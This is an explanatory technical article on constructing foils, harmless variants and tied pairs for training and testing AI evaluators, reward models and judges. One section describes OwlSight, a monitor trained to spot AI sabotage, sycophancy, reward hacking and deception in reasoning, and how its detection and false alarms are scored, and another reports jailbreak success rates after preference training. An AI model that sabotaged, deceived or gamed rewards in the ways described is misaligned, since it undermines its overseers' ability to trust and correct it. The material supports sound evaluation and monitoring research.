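Software can first discard edits that left the text unchanged. *Beyond Scores* (2026) inspected 20 pairs for each type of planted error and usually found at most one failure, nearly always an unchanged text. A sample that small is only a rough check. If none of 20 random pairs has a wrong label, the true rate of wrong labels could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). If none of 100 does, the limit falls to 3%.

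At least three people should then judge each pair independently. They should probably choose the better answer before they know which one is the foil, so that the label doesn't influence them. Afterwards they can see the definition of the error and the two texts with the differences marked, and label the edit valid, invalid or ambiguous, as the annotators in *Time to REFLECT* (2026) did. One person isn't enough, because of the BLiMP pairs that a single judge flagged, only 16% had labels that the other judges rejected. Experts make mistakes too. *Cerebro* (2021) puts the error rate for judging whether a mutant is equivalent at about 20%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) cites a study in which each mutant took 15 minutes, and at that pace three people would need 225 hours for 300 items. If that takes too long, they can check a random sample of each type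 of error, plus every pair that a model flags.

Disagreement is common even among specialists. When Delcourt and colleagues had pairs of annotators review 428 complaints that AI judges had made about diagrams, paired annotators gave the same label only 65% of the time. Another annotator settled the disagreements, but the researchers acknowledge that this did not make the task less ambiguous.

The builder should therefore ask the people who disagree for their reasons before deciding what to do with an item. If one of them overlooked a fact, a source can settle the matter. If the question has two reasonable readings, the builder can reword it and have new people judge the pair. Items that still divide people shouldn't count towards the main score. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) similarly excludes 25 edits (out of 300) that failed its checks from its main conclusions. The builder can publish the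 disputed items separately, with the share of people who chose each answer and the number of disputed items for each type of error. These may well be the hardest items, and a test that silently drops them will make evaluators look better than they are.

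## Adding changes that should not alter the verdict

A foil set can have correct labels and no obvious artifacts and still reward the wrong skill. Suppose a script makes every foil in the citation test by editing one reference in a good answer. An evaluator that recognizes invented references passes, but so does one that penalizes any edited reference, perhaps because the new text fits the rest of the answer slightly less well. To distinguish the two, the script could also make harmless changes, such as writing out an abbreviated journal name or replacing an author's initial with the first name. The table shows how often three imaginary evaluators would give the right verdict.

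| Evaluator | Harmful edits | Harmless edits |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes invented references | 100% | 100% |
| Penalizes any edit | 100% | 0% |
| Ignores all edits | 0% | 100% |

A test needs harmless edits even if it includes unedited answers. Unedited answers show how often an evaluator raises false alarms, as clean copies of papers do in tests of AI reviewers, but an evaluator that penalizes any edit would still accept all of them. The same program should make both the harmless edits and the edits that create foils, so that an evaluator can't identify the foils from traces the program leaves.

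### Brown, blue and chestnut grass

Research on images and captions calls a harmless change to a caption a "hard positive" and a harmful one a "hard negative". Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues tested whether CLIP models can tell the two apart in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024). They took 56,191 pairs of true and false captions from existing benchmarks and added a harmless variant of each true caption, which gave 112,382 hard negatives and hard positives in total.

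In 27,443 items, the edits replace a word or phrase. If the true caption has a cutting board "next to" a pan, the false one has it "far from" the pan and the harmless variant has it "near" the pan. In the other 28,748, the edits swap phrases. "The crouched cat and the open door" becomes false as "the open cat and the crouched door" but stays true as "the open door and the crouched cat".

The older benchmarks only require the original caption to score higher than the false one. Kamath and colleagues also required the harmless variant to score higher than the false one. The added requirement lowered accuracy by an average of 12.9 percentage points for the original CLIP and by up to 38.7 points for seven versions fine-tuned on hard negatives. People got about 99% of a sample of 200 items right.

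One item shows what went wrong. These are three models' scores for captions of the same image.

| Caption | Original CLIP | Fine-tuned on hard negatives | Fine-tuned on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown grass (original) | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| Blue grass (false) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| Chestnut grass (harmless) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

The original CLIP scores "blue" slightly higher than "brown". Fine-tuning on hard negatives corrects this, so the model passes the older test. But it now scores "chestnut" lower than "blue".

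The 12.9-point drop is hard to interpret by itself, because a model that guessed would drop by 16.7 points, from 50% to 33.3%. A more informative measure, which can be calculated from the published figures, is how often a model ranks the harmless caption above the false one. For replaced words, the original CLIP did this about 55% of the time. DAC-LLM, whose accuracy dropped by 38.7 points, did it about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Yet DAC-LLM scored 87.6% on the older test, compared with 61.6% for the original CLIP. Fine-tuning had raised the test score without making the model any better at telling a harmless replacement from a harmful one.

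Kamath and colleagues explain this by noting that every minimally edited caption in such training is false. The model can therefore reduce its loss by learning to detect edits, without learning which edits change the meaning. When words were replaced, DAC-LLM's scores averaged 0.160 for original captions, 0.134 for false ones and 0.131 for harmless ones, which fits this explanation. Before fine-tuning, CLIP gave the original captions an average of 0.234, so fine-tuning lowered their scores too. This could cause errors wherever people use a fixed score as a cutoff, for example to filter training data.

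### What training on both kinds repaired

To fix the problem, the researchers had a Llama 2 model write a harmless variant of each of 591,753 captions. They also generated a false variant of each, then fine-tuned CLIP on the original captions and both variants. The table gives the percentage of items each model got right on the older test and on the stricter one, which includes the harmless variant.

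| Model | Replaced words, older test | Replaced words, stricter test | Swapped phrases, older test | Swapped phrases, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 60.5 | 49.6 |
| Hard negatives only | 73.9 | 55.7 | 74.3 | 60.5 |
| Both kinds | 69.0 | 58.0 | 73.2 | 61.1 |
| Both kinds, swaps only | 63.9 | 51.6 | 73.0 | 61.9 |
| Both kinds, replacements only | 70.9 | 59.0 | 69.7 | 55.6 |
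| Guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| People | 97 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

Adding harmless variants raised accuracy on the stricter test by 2.3 points for replaced words and 0.6 points for swaps, but lowered it on the older test. The model also ranked the two true captions more consistently. The share of items where it ranked one above the false caption and the other below fell from 21.0% to 16.9% for replaced words and from 25.1% to 22.9% for swaps. The gains were modest, and the model remained far behind people.

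Training on harmless changes alone doesn't work either. A model fine-tuned without the false captions scored only 49.8% and 51.2% on the stricter test, apparently because it had learned that edits never matter.

Training on one type of edit did little for the other. The model trained only on swaps scored 51.6% on replaced words, and the one trained only on replacements scored 55.6% on swaps. Earlier models trained on a single type of hard negative had scored about the same on the other type (50.4% and 57.7%), so the harmless variants seem to have added almost nothing there. The paper doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that the two types require different knowledge. Accepting "near" for "next to" requires knowing that the phrases mean roughly the same thing, while accepting a swap requires tracking which adjective belongs to which noun.

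A foil set should therefore include harmless changes of the same type as each harmful one. If some foils alter a paper's title and others alter the claim it supports, the harmless changes should alter titles and claims too. Free paraphrases are probably a poor substitute. When other researchers added them to the training of a model called SVLC, its score on the stricter test hardly changed for replaced words (from 44.5% to 45.0%) but fell from 61.6% to 45.4% for swaps.

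### Tied pairs for reward models

For a reward model, the equivalent of a harmless change is a tied pair, meaning two equally good answers that differ in something irrelevant. If m is the difference between their rewards, the loss is

tie loss = −½ [log sigmoid(m) + log sigmoid(−m)],

which is lowest when m is 0. This is the average of the ordinary losses for naming either answer the winner, so labelling the winner by coin toss has the same effect on average. In the linear version of the Bradley-Terry model, a training step with step size 1 changes the weights by

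−(P − ½) × (x(a) − x(b)),

where P is the probability the evaluator gives to answer a.

Given a tied pair of correct answers that differ only in length, by (0, 1, 0), the evaluator with weights (2, 2, 0) for correctness, length and politeness prefers the long answer with probability 88%. One training step on this pair lowers the length weight by 0.38, to 1.62, and leaves the correctness weight at 2. After three steps the length weight is about 1, and the evaluator prefers a short correct answer to a long wrong one with probability 73%, up from 50%. Training still needs ordinary pairs, because a reward model that gave every answer the same reward would minimize the tie loss.

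A tie has no effect if the evaluator already gives both answers the same reward. In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya and colleagues therefore train a model on ordinary pairs, use it to calculate m for a pool of candidate ties, and keep the ties where m is furthest from zero. They tested this on hotel choices like those in their earlier experiment. Each tie paired the better hotel with a copy that had another hotel's irrelevant details. When the irrelevant details favored the worse hotel, the model chose correctly 92.1% of the time after training with 500 selected ties, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ones. In a similar experiment, safe answers usually contained more emojis than unsafe ones during training and fewer during testing. The model chose correctly 68.4% of the time with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

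These ties were reliable because the researchers controlled which details mattered. With ordinary answers, selecting by m could favor pairs that are not really ties. If a supposedly harmless rewrite introduced a mistake, a good reward model would give the two answers very different rewards, and the method would be likely to select that pair. Someone should therefore check the selected ties before training on them.

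Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, avoid some of this risk by making ties without rewriting anything. They take two answers to one question and attach both to an unrelated question, so that neither is relevant. They combine these ties with pairs in which a language model has made an answer better or worse in one respect, such as accuracy. All four versions of the method that included ties had higher average scores than the version without them, on both RewardBench and its reworded variant, reWordBench. One of the four used paraphrases as ties, although the researchers warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change an answer's quality. With ties based on unrelated questions, a reward model could learn to give all off-topic answers the same low reward and still favor longer answers when they are on topic.

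The 102 questions in the "ties" domain of RewardBench 2 test whether a reward model treats equally good answers alike. Suppose the question asks for a color of the rainbow, and a reward model scores "red" 6, "green" 4, "violet" 2 and the wrong answer "brown" 1. It ranks every right answer above the wrong one, but the right answers differ from each other by up to 4 points, while "violet" beats "brown" by only 1. A language model trained with these rewards would gain more by switching from "violet" to "red" than by switching from "brown" to "violet".

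Scores on ties don't always follow overall quality. In Malik and colleagues' results, the reward model with the best overall score got 81.2 on ties, behind several models that scored lower overall. Training data can make a large difference. The best reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 and 56.0 on ties when trained on each of two preference datasets alone, but 87.6 when trained on both. It is unclear why the combination helped so much.

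### Innocent behavior that resembles misconduct

A monitor looks for misconduct in what an AI system does or writes. Harmless behavior is difficult for a monitor to judge when it looks like misconduct, such as when a model notices that it could cheat on a test and decides not to. A monitor that has only seen cheating and ordinary work might flag any mention of cheating.

*OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes such look-alikes in the training data for a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. The monitor receives a description of a behavior and decides whether the reasoning shows it. The paper calls the look-alikes "hard negatives" because the behavior is absent, so the monitor should not flag them. In work on captions and reward models, a hard negative is the wrong answer, so combining datasets from the two fields requires checking which meaning the labels have.

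The table shows the number of training examples for four kinds of misconduct. Sycophancy here means changing a judgment to suit someone else's view, and reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored.

| Behavior | Misconduct | Innocent look-alikes | Other innocent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Sycophancy (general descriptions) | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Reward hacking | 616 | 216 | 612 |
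| Deception | 518 | 44 | 786 |

In the look-alikes for sycophancy, someone pushes the model towards a particular answer and the model doesn't follow, while in the other innocent cases nobody pushes. Some misconduct examples are failed attempts, including half of those for sabotage, so the monitor can't simply check whether the attempt succeeded.

Look-alikes make up only about 5% of the innocent cases for deception. OwlSight did worse on deception than two of the four general-purpose language models it was compared with when the behavior was described in specific terms. The shortage of look-alikes may be one reason, but the categories differ in many other ways, and the main experiments did not include a monitor trained without look-alikes.

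The researchers also kept the reasoning the same and changed the description of the behavior to one that didn't apply. OwlSight gave the description that applied a higher score in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the category. Rewording the descriptions without changing their meaning altered these figures by at most three percentage points. But for sabotage, the descriptions that didn't apply still scored 0.83 on average, compared with 1.00 for those that did. OwlSight ranked the two correctly 99% of the time, but it could still raise many false alarms unless the threshold was very high.

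### Scoring detection and restraint together

Ordinary accuracy can hide a lack of either detection or restraint. If 95 of 100 transcripts are innocent, a monitor that never flags anything is 95% accurate. Yan and colleagues instead use the product

detection rate × restraint rate,

where the detection rate is the share of misconduct that the monitor flags and the restraint rate is the share of innocent cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, as does one that flags nothing. An evaluator that penalizes every edit also scores 0 if half the edits are harmless, because its restraint rate on those edits is 0. Flagging half of all cases at random gives 25%.

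With specific descriptions, OwlSight averaged 69.6% across 11 categories, the score a monitor would get if both its rates were 83%. It scored only 18.0% for reward hacking, less than random flagging would. Using the same threshold for every category may partly explain this. QwenGuard, a model built to detect a fixed list of harmful content, scored 80.5% on attempts to bypass a model's safety rules but 0% in seven other categories.

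The product of the detection and restraint rates can still hide oversensitivity if look-alikes are rare. Suppose they make up 10% of the innocent cases, and a monitor catches all misconduct but also flags every look-alike and no other innocent cases. Its restraint rate and overall score are both 90%, but on misconduct and look-alikes alone it scores 0. A test should therefore report the restraint rate for look-alikes separately. For evaluators that rank answers instead of flagging them, the stricter caption test similarly measures the share of items on which both the good answer and its harmless variant rank above the foil.

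## Choosing foils for training an evaluator

In the Bradley-Terry model, a pair that the evaluator already ranks correctly with 99% confidence changes the evaluator's weights only a fiftieth as much as a pair it ranks with 50% confidence. If an evaluator already rejects invented papers with absurd titles, ten thousand more of them will teach it almost nothing. Hard-negative mining looks for foils that the evaluator still ranks incorrectly, or only barely ranks correctly.

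### Mining step by step

Mining starts with a question, a good answer and a pool of candidate foils. The candidates may come from existing texts or from a language model that answers the question many times. The current evaluator scores every candidate. The builder removes any that are correct, keeps the wrong ones with the highest scores, and trains the evaluator on those. After training, different wrong answers score highest, so the builder scores the pool again and repeats the process.

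*OSReward* (2026) applies this to a judge that decides whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. The judge began as a general model that approved nearly everything. Training on examples that included many real failed runs corrected most of this leniency, but the judge still approved some failed runs. It could often judge these runs correctly when given several attempts, so the developers collected the runs for a second stage of training.

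### The weight on each foil

Some losses do part of this work automatically. InfoNCE, which is widely used to train models that match one item with another, compares a good answer with many foils at once. Let s₊ be the similarity between the question and the good answer, as the model measures it, and s_i the similarity between the question and foil i. The loss is

L = −log [ e^(s₊/τ) / ( e^(s₊/τ) + Σ_j e^(s_j/τ) ) ],

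where τ is a positive number called the temperature. With a single foil, this is the Bradley-Terry loss with rewards of s/τ.

The slope of the loss with respect to s_i is

(1/τ) × e^(s_i/τ) / ( e^(s₊/τ) + Σ_j e^(s_j/τ) ),

so training pushes every foil's similarity down, and pushes hardest on the foils that are most similar to the question. Since the denominator is the same for every foil, foil i receives a share of the total push equal to e^(s_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(s_j/τ). Suppose the good answer has a similarity of 0.8 and three foils have 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1.

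| Foil's similarity | e^(s/0.1) | Share at τ = 0.1 | e^(s/0.5) | Share at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1,096.6 | 98.0% | 4.06 | 57.1% |
| 0.3 | 20.1 | 1.8% | 1.82 | 25.7% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.2% | 1.22 | 17.2% |

At the lower temperature, the two easier foils have almost no effect on training. A low temperature can't replace mining for hard foils, though, because it only redistributes the gradient among foils already in the comparison.

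### How difficult foils should be

Harder foils can teach an evaluator one thing at the expense of another. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) used InfoNCE to train image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers, on images that varied in color, shape and texture, with ten options for each. When the foils were easy or the temperature was high, the encoders represented color well but shape and texture poorly. Harder foils or a lower temperature reversed this. The researchers call losing a useful feature "feature suppression". The training loss didn't reveal it, because across 33 encoders a lower loss went with better predictions of color but worse ones of shape and texture.

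They also proved two results about an idealized version of the loss, with independent, uniformly distributed features and infinitely many foils. First, an encoder that ignores a given feature can reach the same minimum loss as one that distinguishes it. Second, if the good item and all its foils share a feature, any encoder that minimizes the loss ignores that feature. This is worse than in the linear Bradley-Terry model, where a shared feature keeps whatever weight it had.

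If that carries over to reward models, an evaluator whose only training foils are polished, relevant answers with one invented reference could get worse at rejecting irrelevant answers. Including some easy foils would be a simple precaution. Robinson and colleagues' remedy also combines two levels of difficulty, by averaging the ordinary loss with a harder version in which they shift the encodings to weaken whichever features currently separate the good item from its foils.

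Noise-contrastive estimation offers another reason not to make foils as hard as possible. This method fits a probability distribution by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial samples, called noise, which act as foils. The classifier's task is hardest when the noise has the same distribution as the data, but such noise does not always give the best estimates, contrary to a common assumption. *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen, 2022) calculated how accurately the method estimates the distribution's parameters from a fixed number of samples. For the variance of a bell curve, with equal amounts of data and bell-shaped noise, the best noise had 3.84 times the variance of the data.

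They also derived the best noise of any shape in two limiting cases, where almost all the samples are noise or where the noise is already close to the data. For a single parameter, its density is proportional to

p(x) × |g(x)|,

where p(x) is the density of the data and g(x) is the rate at which log p(x) changes with the parameter. If the parameter is the mean μ of a bell curve with variance 1, then g(x) = x − μ. The best noise is therefore absent at the mean, where the data are densest, and most common one standard deviation to either side. A useful foil, by analogy, is one that is fairly plausible and whose score would change if the evaluator's idea of a good answer were slightly off.

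The analogy is limited because the theory concerns a few parameters and a noise distribution with a known density. But the case against making foils indistinguishable from good answers is even stronger for reward models, since every answer would then get the same reward under Pukdee and colleagues' formula.

### When the hardest candidate is correct

The main risk of mining is that the "wrong" answers with the highest scores are often right. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates are unmarked correct answers, and that the evaluator ranks 8 of them in its top 20. A foil picked from the top 20 then has a 40% chance of being mislabelled, compared with 1% for one picked at random from all the candidates. As the evaluator improves, more correct answers rise to the top. InfoNCE makes the damage worse. If the foil with similarity 0.7 were correct, 98% of the push at τ = 0.1 would be in the wrong direction.

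The usual safeguard is to check candidates by something other than the evaluator's own score. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, did this for a benchmark of AI agents' work, using a method they also recommend for producing training data. Three judges that had produced none of the work scored each candidate from 1 to 5. If their scores differed by two points or more, or they disagreed about a critical fault, the case went to further review, and the researchers discarded it if it remained ambiguous. Another judge then compared the two sides of each pair directly. Finally, two people independently judged 291 pairs. Their agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 across the four types of task, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yan and colleagues likewise left out cases without a stable label when they trained their monitor.

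Another safeguard is to avoid foils that are very easy or very hard to detect. Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, began with about 600,000 solutions to mathematics problems. A program compared each one with a reference solution and checked for contradictions, missing steps and faulty algebra. The researchers removed nonsense, nearly perfect solutions and hopeless ones, which left about 280,000, and chose roughly 10,000 pairs in which the foil was moderately wrong. In one problem, someone buys four notebooks at $3 each with a 10% discount and pays with $20. The foil correctly calculates the total as $10.80, but then subtracts $12 from $20 and gives the change as $8.

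The researchers used these pairs to train three small language models by direct preference optimization. The models scored 1.6 to 3.0 percentage points higher on two mathematics tests than after training on random pairs of right and wrong solutions. Difficulty may not explain the whole gain, because the program also screened the good solutions and gave some pairs more weight. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) compares types of wrong solution more directly. Training with nearly correct solutions raised average accuracy by 2.0 points compared with using no wrong solutions, while training with clearly invalid ones lowered it by 0.5. Both results are about models that solve problems, so they are only indirect evidence about evaluators.

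### Edits, near misses and real failures

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct comparison in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. They built reward models for text about images, usually by training only a linear scoring layer on the internal activations of an existing model. The good answers were human-written captions. A simple program made most of the foils by editing these captions, for example by changing the description of a fence from red to blue.

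Captions taken from other images made poor foils. A reward model trained only on them got 99% of its training comparisons right but scored 55.9% on a public benchmark, slightly below the untrained model's 56.3%. With edited captions as foils, it scored 58.2%. The model can reject an unrelated caption for being off topic, so training on such captions teaches it little about accuracy.

The difficulty of the edited captions hardly affected benchmark scores. When the program changed one word per caption, the reward model got 82% of new pairs of the same kind right. When the program changed every color, number and spatial word, nearly 14 per caption, this rose to 99.6%, but scores on two public benchmarks moved by less than one point. The content of the edits mattered more. The researchers trained two reward models on different quarters of the edited captions, the first with edits that CLIP could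 detect and the second with edits it largely missed. The two had almost the same accuracy on one benchmark (60.3% and 59.7%). On another, the first did better on comparisons about invented details (78.4% against 72.0%), while the second did better on reasoning.

A reward model trained on edits can be of little use for choosing among a model's actual outputs. Li and colleagues had a captioning model write 16 captions per image and let a reward model pick one. When the reward model was trained on edits, the captions it picked were no less likely to mention an object absent from the image than the captioning model's default captions. The researchers then collected 3,462 pairs of right and wrong answers that the models had produced, which automatic checks labeled. When the reward model was trained on these pairs, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object was 5.1 points lower than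 with the default captions.

The same reward model scored 61.5% on one of the benchmarks, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for two trained on edits, so someone choosing by benchmark score would have picked the wrong model for this purpose. The gain is less certain than it looks, because the same automatic check labelled the captions for training and measured the result. The researchers didn't test whether the chosen captions were also less informative.

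A near-miss edit is a compromise between an error made by a simple rule and a real failure. *StructReward* (2026) takes correct solutions from the model being trained and has a stronger model rewrite exactly one step, because real failures often contain several errors that affect each other. A program confirms that only one step changed, but this doesn't guarantee that the new step is wrong. Wang, Hu and colleagues used all three sources for their benchmark. About 70% of the agents' work was unedited, 22% had near-miss edits and 8% had errors made by fixed rules.

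Training on planted errors may fail even when they resemble real ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes models trained on about 100,000 incorrect steps in multiplication problems. These steps covered nearly all the errors in 100 of the models' own faulty solutions, but the models still didn't learn to correct themselves. Correcting an error is harder than rejecting an answer, so planted errors might work better for training an evaluator, as CriticGPT's results suggest.

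### Foils for reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole. Its training data tend to have more correct steps than wrong ones, because a solution with one mistake can contain many correct steps. In PRM800K, a widely used dataset, 73% of the steps are correct but only 14% of the solutions are. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) that this imbalance makes the models too likely to accept wrong steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading model, accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps in a benchmark.

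The PRISM method compares steps that could follow the same beginning of a solution. Human labels supplied about 26,000 pairs of right and wrong steps. Using a later step from the same solution as a foil for the current one brought the total to about 220,000 pairs. For a quadratic equation, for example, the foil might state the final root before the simplifications that lead to it. Such a foil is relevant, has the same style as the right step, and requires no new labels.

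| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Human-labelled pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| The same pairs, from easy to hard | 60.6% | 7.2% |
| Later steps added, each step scored separately | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Later steps added, in pairs, from easy to hard (PRISM) | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The later steps helped much more as foils in pairs than as separate examples, but the model also rejected three times as many right steps. This can still be worthwhile in best-of-n sampling. Suppose half of all answers are right, and the evaluator approves right and wrong answers at the rates in the table. An answer picked at random from the approved ones would be right 58% of the time with the original model and 65% of the time with PRISM. Drawing more samples mostly makes up for rejecting right answers, but it doesn't remove the limit that accepting wrong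 ones puts on accuracy.

However, a later step may be true and wrong only because it comes too early. PRISM may teach a model to penalize skipped steps more than false ones, which could be one reason it rejects more correct steps. Phrases such as "therefore, the answer is" could also reveal that a foil comes from the end of a solution. PRISM discards any pair in which the starting model scores the foil above the correct step, because such pairs are often too hard to learn from. This removes some bad labels, but also the mistakes that mining is supposed to find.

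Wrong answers can also help produce the step labels used in training. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, score a step by how much it raises the log-probability that a language model gives to the right final answer, minus the average rise for several wrong ones. A step that doubles the probability of the right answer and of every wrong one scores zero, because it has only made the model more likely to give an answer. The wrong answers come from the model itself or, when it keeps getting the problem right, from simple edits such as changing a sign.

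The researchers trained process reward models on these labels and measured how often each model scored a right step above a wrong one, where chance is 0.5. The rate was 0.765 with labels from the full formula, 0.419 with labels that ignored the wrong answers, and 0.725 with labels based only on the wrong answers. In this case, then, the foils supplied most of the information.

### Good answers from one model, foils from another

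A convenient way to make training pairs is to take the good answer from a strong model and the foil from the model in training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects safety. They trained six language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by direct preference optimization, using 10,000 safety-related prompts and several sources of answers. They gave each model 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5. An attack counted as successful if the reply got a 5, the most harmful rating. The averages below are calculated from the published results for the six models.

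| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average attack success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Model in training | 54% | 30–66% |
| Larger open model | Model in training | 55% | 33–69% |
| Best of six models' answers | Worst of the six | 28% | 3–45% |
| Best of eleven models' answers | Worst of the eleven | 22% | 4–39% |
| Original dataset, labelled by people | Original dataset | 26% | 4–41% |
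| Best of the model's own answers | Worst of its own answers | 14% | 1–29% |

Using GPT-4o's answers as the good ones led to almost four times as many successful attacks as using the model's own best answers. The source of the good answers made little difference on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

The comparison between GPT-4o's answers and the trained model's own changes both the source of the answers and how they were ranked. A reward model picked the best and worst of the model's own answers, but the researchers assumed that GPT-4o's answer was better than the trained model's. In some of those pairs, the safer answer may have been labeled as the worse one. The rows for six and eleven models are more informative because a reward model chose both answers there too, and attacks still succeeded more often than with the model's own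 answers.

The researchers think the models learned to recognize the source of an answer. A linear classifier separated GPT-4o's answers from the trained models' almost perfectly, while a model's own best and worst answers overlapped. With GPT-4o's answers, the training loss also fell to nearly zero within a few steps, which suggests the task was too easy. But the classifier could also have succeeded because the answers differed in safety, so its success alone doesn't prove that the models relied on a superficial cue.

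The researchers tried to identify the cue but failed. For one model, they used the preferred answers in the original dataset as the good ones and the model's own answers as foils, and attacks succeeded 51% of the time. The rate was 49% when they matched the average length of the two sides, 60% when they removed odd formatting, and 53% when they matched relevance. With only 100 requests, most of these differences could be due to chance.

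This experiment trained language models rather than evaluators, but direct preference optimization uses the same Bradley-Terry loss as many reward models, so a reward model could pick up the same shortcut. Li and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained a reward model to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. The reward model scored 36% on a benchmark where chance is 50%, and among a model's captions, it favored those with more invented details. It had presumably learned to recognize human writing, which doesn't help when a model wrote all the candidates.

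### When the foils fall behind

Foils taken from the model in training, called the policy in reinforcement learning, work only for a while because the policy changes. The reward model usually learns from people's comparisons of answers from an early version of the policy. Suppose that version cites papers that don't exist. Once the reward model penalizes this, the policy may start citing real papers for claims they don't make, and the old foils contain few examples of that.

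Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that more data from the old policy wouldn't solve the problem. A reward model generally can't reproduce human preferences exactly, so training finds the closest fit for the answers in its data. Even with unlimited data from the old policy, that fit is usually not the closest one for the new policy's answers.

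Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old pairs, but to give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. For answers a and b, the weight is

w = [π_new(a) × π_new(b)] / [π_old(a) × π_old(b)],

where π_new(a) is the probability that the current policy writes answer a. If the current policy is three times as likely as the old one to write each answer, the pair counts nine times as much. If it is half as likely to write each, the pair counts a quarter as much.

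The researchers tested this with a small language model that wrote summaries, using a large reward model in place of human judgment to compare them with reference summaries. Standard reinforcement learning won 62.9% of these comparisons, and the new method won 73.6% after three rounds. The weights may explain only a small part of this gain. Because they vary enormously, the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.01. The method also changes a penalty that keeps the policy close to an earlier version of itself, so the policy can move further in each round. In a separate run, changing only the penalty raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and adding the weights for two rounds raised it to 68.6%.

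Reweighting also can't add errors that the old data lack. If no old answer cites a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't make, the builder has to collect new answers from the current policy and check them. This takes much more work when a person has to read the cited papers than when a program can look for objects in an image. Keeping some of the old foils would also be sensible, since a policy could go back to inventing papers if a retrained evaluator stopped penalizing it.

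## Choosing what a judge sees side by side

Even a well-trained judge can give different verdicts on the same answer, depending on what it compares the answer with. A judge might give 8 out of 10 to an answer with one invented citation when it reads that answer alone. The flaw is easier to notice beside an otherwise identical answer with a real citation, but it makes no difference to the comparison if the other answer cites the same invented paper. Whoever sets up the comparison is therefore choosing foils again, after the judge has been trained.

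### Single scores and pairwise choices

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, compared how easily irrelevant features sway judges that score answers one at a time and judges that choose between two. They took pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, and recorded which answer each judge preferred. A language model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more agreeable, with instructions not to change its facts or correct its mistakes. The rewritten answer won about 35% of the time when judges compared the two answers directly, and about 9% of the time when they scored each one separately from 1 to 7.

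A low figure here could mean that the scores are insensitive, since a judge that gave every answer a 4 would never change its verdict. Another experiment in the paper makes this less likely. Its prompts had formatting rules that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. When both answers followed all the rules and differed only in style, separate scores were equal in 85% to 93% of cases, while direct comparisons ended in a tie in only 2% to 7%, although judges were allowed to declare ties. When one answer broke a rule or two but sounded more assertive, direct comparisons became much less accurate, while the accuracy of separate scores hardly changed. This suggests that the separate scores did reflect the errors. However, the errors were obvious, and the judges were open models from 2024.

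Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a large advantage for direct comparison. The measure was recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (Q_judge − Q_random) / (Q_best − Q_random),

where each Q is the average quality of the answers chosen by that method. On 7,000 pairs of answers, GPT-5 had a recovery of 21.1% when it scored each answer from 0 to 100, and 61.2% when it compared the two directly. The scores were tied in 59.8% of pairs, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different numbers, whereas direct comparison left 3.9% tied. In 3,662 pairs the scores were tied although the reference labels favored one answer. Direct comparison nearly always picked a winner in these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

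The two results are compatible. Suppose a judge rates two answers internally at 82 and 81 points but reports scores in steps of five. Both answers get 80, and only a direct comparison reveals the difference. This is useful if the lower answer contains a small error, but if the answers are equally good and one merely sounds more confident, the judge prefers it for an irrelevant reason. Landesberg's pairs mostly differed in quality, while Tripathi and colleagues built theirs so that style was the only difference or favored the worse answer.

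In best-of-n sampling, direct comparison isn't always better than scoring answers separately. When Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs among four answers, recovery was 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini, against 26.2% with separate scores, and 68.6% for GPT-5, against 79.8%. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts. One possible reason is that pairwise verdicts can contradict each other. In 8% to 11% of the cases that Tripathi and colleagues examined, a Llama 3 judge preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C.

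A third answer can change how a judge orders the other two. Tripathi and colleagues asked Llama 3 judges to rank three answers, then replaced one of the answers. This reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the judge and on whether the replaced answer came first or last.

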